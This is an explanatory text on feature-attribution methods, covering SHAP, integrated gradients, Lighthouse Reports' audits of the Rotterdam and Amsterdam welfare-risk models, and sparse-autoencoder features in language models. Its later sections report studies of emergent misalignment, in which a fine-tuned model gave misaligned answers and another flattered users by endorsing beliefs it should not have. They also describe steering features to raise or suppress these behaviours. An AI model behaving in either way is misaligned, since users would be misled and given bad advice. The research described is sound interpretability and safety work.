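SHAP switches the features one at a time and averages over all orders. It gives the same result as integrated gradients in a linear model with independent features, but the two can disagree in other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. The first number is the smaller along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients give it the whole 1. If we switch one number at a time, the output stays at 0 until both are switched. Each number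 is switched last in one of the two orders, so Shapley values give each 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective". They prefer integrated gradients for deep networks partly because it needs less computation. It takes 20 to 300 runs of the network, whereas an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be switched in far too many orders to try them all. They also suspect that the half-switched images could produce misleading results, because these images may look like nothing in the training data.

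### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Integrated gradients don't work for decision trees. If a tree adds 0.1 to the score of everyone under 30, the slope for age is 0 at 25 and at 35, and the whole effect is a jump at 30. Investigators have to change the inputs and run the model again, as with the resets in the previous section.

The largest public example is a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The version from 2020 and 2021 had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree had up to nine questions and corrected the errors of the trees before it. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model file and accidentally disclosed the training data.

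The journalists made two comparisons for each input. For gender, they first compared the scores of the real men and women in the data. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. The second comparison isolates the input's effect on the score because the two copies are otherwise identical.

| Characteristic | Measure | Real groups | Only this input changed |
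|---|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Share in the high-risk group, relative to all parents' share in the data | 1.7 | 1.09 (one child) |
| Being a woman | Average score compared with men | +0.01 | nearly +0.02 |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Likelihood of a flag compared with those who passed | almost 2 times | over 1.5 times |

Parents were heavily over-represented among high scores, but mostly because of other inputs that are correlated with parenthood, such as past relationships. For women, the isolated effect was larger than the real gap because other inputs partly offset it. The two columns measure different things, as the adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios did for CNAF's model.

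Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, a larger effect than changing only gender or parenthood, and younger people received higher scores. Age also ranked first in Rotterdam's own evaluation, with nearly three times the importance of the next variable. But only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of the city's recipients. The measured effect of being young therefore describes how the model scores young people, and is only weak evidence about the people themselves.

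Because the model is not linear, no single number describes the effect of gender. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for people with children. Lighthouse therefore also tested combinations of traits. When it changed everyone in the data to a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the high-risk threshold, over five times as many as when it changed everyone to a single Dutch man.

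Some inputs can't sensibly change alone, so Lighthouse found more than 130 rules that link inputs and changed the linked ones together. For example, when it set someone to "parent", it also gave them at least one child. Unlikely combinations remained possible, such as a person over 60 with a young child. Lighthouse also lacked the results of the investigations, so it could show who got higher scores but not whether the model was wrong about them more often. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

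### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems by choosing a model that people can read. Its Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation, was an explainable boosting machine. A model of this type learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up their heights:

score = intercept + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In a generalised additive model, a curve for each feature replaces the coefficient, and the curve's height at an applicant's value is that feature's contribution. A developer can plot the curve to see the feature's effect directly, without gradients or Shapley values. Software usually shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, so the contributions are centred. Some versions of the model also include terms for pairs of features.

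According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender, ethnic background or other protected characteristics. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city tested the first version on past applications and had staff check the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The results for citizenship depend on how one counts errors:

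| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | **53.0%** |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | **17.7%** |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | **43.9%** |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | **39.6%** | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training cases so that non-Western nationality was no longer associated with being "investigation-worthy". On the past applications, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants.

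In a live pilot from June to August 2023, however, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than caseworkers did, but didn't find problems at a noticeably higher rate. The city shelved it that November. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the number of wrongful flags but not why the bias reversed.

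Readable curves could not have settled the matter, because explaining a score doesn't show whether the flag was wrong.

### Features inside a language model

A harmful answer from a language model rarely depends on one word of the prompt, so ranking individual words often doesn't explain the failure well. Researchers often rank features inside the model instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, that are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large set. OpenAI reports that people can often interpret these features.

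These internal features have no natural unit. Each one contributes its activation (how strongly it is present) multiplied by its direction, so after training, a researcher could divide a feature's activations by ten and make its direction ten times as long without changing that contribution. But if a regression used the feature to predict harmful answers, its coefficient would have to become ten times as large. The feature could then jump to the top of a list of raw coefficients, even though the product of its coefficient and activation had not changed. Measuring income in thousands of euros instead of euros causes the same problem, but people know what a euro is worth and have no such intuition for a unit of activation.

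### Ranking the features behind refusals

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) rank internal features by raw coefficient in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. To trace how individual training examples change a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, they first needed a simple formula for refusal. They selected 75 SAE features whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Using these features, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the log-probability that the model's answer begins with "I can't".

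In the version fitted to 5,326 harmful prompts, the largest coefficient is +5.12, for a weak detector of general requests for information. Nearly all the other large coefficients are negative, and several belong to features that detect harmful content, such as discrimination. At first sight, the model seems to become less likely to refuse when it detects harm.

The ranking of features changes for a single prompt. Habibi and colleagues give the full calculation for a prompt that asked for a story portraying people with a genetic mutation as inferior. The model agreed to write it. Four of the features are below.

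| Internal feature | Coefficient | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| General informational requests | **+5.12** | 0.18 | +0.94 |
| Systemic harm and discrimination | −2.58 | 2.33 | −6.03 |
| Stereotyping protected groups as inferior | −1.52 | 1.94 | −2.95 |
| Manipulative abuse or grooming | −1.30 | 5.00 | **−6.48** |

The grooming feature's coefficient isn't among the ten largest, but the feature contributes most because its activation is so high. If its activations were a tenth as large, its coefficient would be about −13 and it would top both rankings (ignoring the ridge penalty). It is also odd that a grooming feature dominates the explanation of a story about genetic mutations. A language model wrote the labels, and two researchers who checked 25 of them gave an average mark of 0.76 out of 1.

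Habibi and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative weights, mainly that the model really does fail to refuse these requests. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that most strongly activated a feature for religious and ethnic groups, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. This is good evidence that the main explanation holds for that feature, because the comparison doesn't depend on the regression.

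Another explanation is that some features respond to unrelated things. One feature detects both conspiracy theories and requests for email subject lines, and they attribute its negative coefficient to the harmless email requests. This can't fully explain it, because the coefficient is about as negative in the regressions fitted only to harmful prompts. They also interpret the large positive weight on informational requests as a correction for other features, since that feature is associated with *fewer* refusals in the raw data. In this respect, the feature resembles the suppressors discussed earlier.

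Another possible explanation is that the regression has no intercept. A prompt that activated none of the 75 features would score 0, and a log-probability of 0 means the model is certain to begin with "I can't". But the scores that separate refusals from compliance are near −28. Since activations can't be negative, negative coefficients have to lower every prompt's score by about that much, even for prompts the model refuses. A feature that is often active could therefore get a negative weight without making refusal any less likely. Refitting with an intercept would show how much of the pattern remains, and centred contributions would explain the single prompt more meaningfully.

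A more basic difference from the welfare models is that CNAF's coefficients were the rule that produced the scores, whereas this regression only approximates a language model, and not very closely. It classified 67.3% of new harmful prompts correctly, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common answer. Habibi and colleagues therefore treat the coefficients as a rough guide to the direction of effects. When they refitted the regression on three samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, any two of the resulting lists of the top five features had only two to four in common.

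### Checking a ranking by intervention

A more direct test is to change an internal feature and see whether the model's answers change. In a method called steering, researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model generates text. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) used steering to check a ranking of the features behind misaligned answers.

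Their first model had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, to the same prompts. For each feature and answer they calculated roughly

attribution = slope × (activation − average activation)

where the slope is the effect on the log-probability of that answer. This is a centred contribution with the gradient in place of the coefficient. The formula uses the feature's direction to calculate both factors, so it makes sense only if all directions have the same length. They then subtracted the attribution for the acceptable answer from that for the misaligned one, which removes much of what the two answers share, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

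For comparison, they also listed the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. When they steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the answers, the attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second experiment, with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Surprisingly, the same feature, connected with provocative and extreme language, topped both attribution lists. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on the lists.

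The results are good evidence that attribution finds better candidates than a difference in activation does. They are weaker evidence about why the model gave a particular answer, because steering shows what a feature can do when researchers change its activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw a similar distinction between the gradient, which finds features that *could* cause an answer, and attribution, which estimates which ones *did*. They also warn that their formula works poorly where the output has flattened out, as in the ReLU example, and suggest integrated gradients for such cases.

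OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from 2025, looks at features whose activations fell after training on bad advice. Several of the 1,000 features with the largest falls were connected with giving helpful advice, and restoring them made misaligned models behave better. The feature with the largest fall also had the strongest effect, bringing the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But the other nine of the ten most effective features ranked between 66th and 950th by size of fall, so the ranking was otherwise a poor guide to a feature's effect.

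Multiplying the coefficient by the value would have missed these features, as it missed the absent guarantor. Detecting their absence requires a baseline model that still has them.

### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that a large class of attribution methods can't guarantee to make such tests unnecessary. The result covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, and linear, meaning that the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. If the model comes from a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how it behaves.

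A model with one feature shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness forces the contribution to equal f(2) − f(0), whatever happens in between:

| Function | Contribution of x | Slope just below x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Someone who knows only that the contribution is 1 can't tell whether a slightly lower x would lower the output, leave it unchanged or raise it. A correctly calculated contribution could therefore mislead a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. Linear models don't have this problem because dividing the contribution by x − b gives β, which is the slope everywhere.

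The theorem shows that attributions can fail for some models in a rich class, not that they are usually wrong. A particular trained network may be much better behaved than the third function in the table. The contribution of 1 also remains correct as a measure of how much higher the output is than at the baseline.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a separate proof about correlated features, such as the welfare office's two counts of the same months. It shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, and that ranking a collinear pair amounts to a coin flip. The paper proposes averaging SHAP values over many models. This gives a steadier ranking but, like the range of importance across equally good models, can't explain why one particular model flagged a case.

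Bilodeau and colleagues advise investigators to state exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. Lighthouse did this in Rotterdam when it asked how scores would change if only gender changed. The model had 315 inputs, so Lighthouse could test every one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with an SAE of two million features, too many to test by steering, so they used attribution to choose a hundred and tested those.
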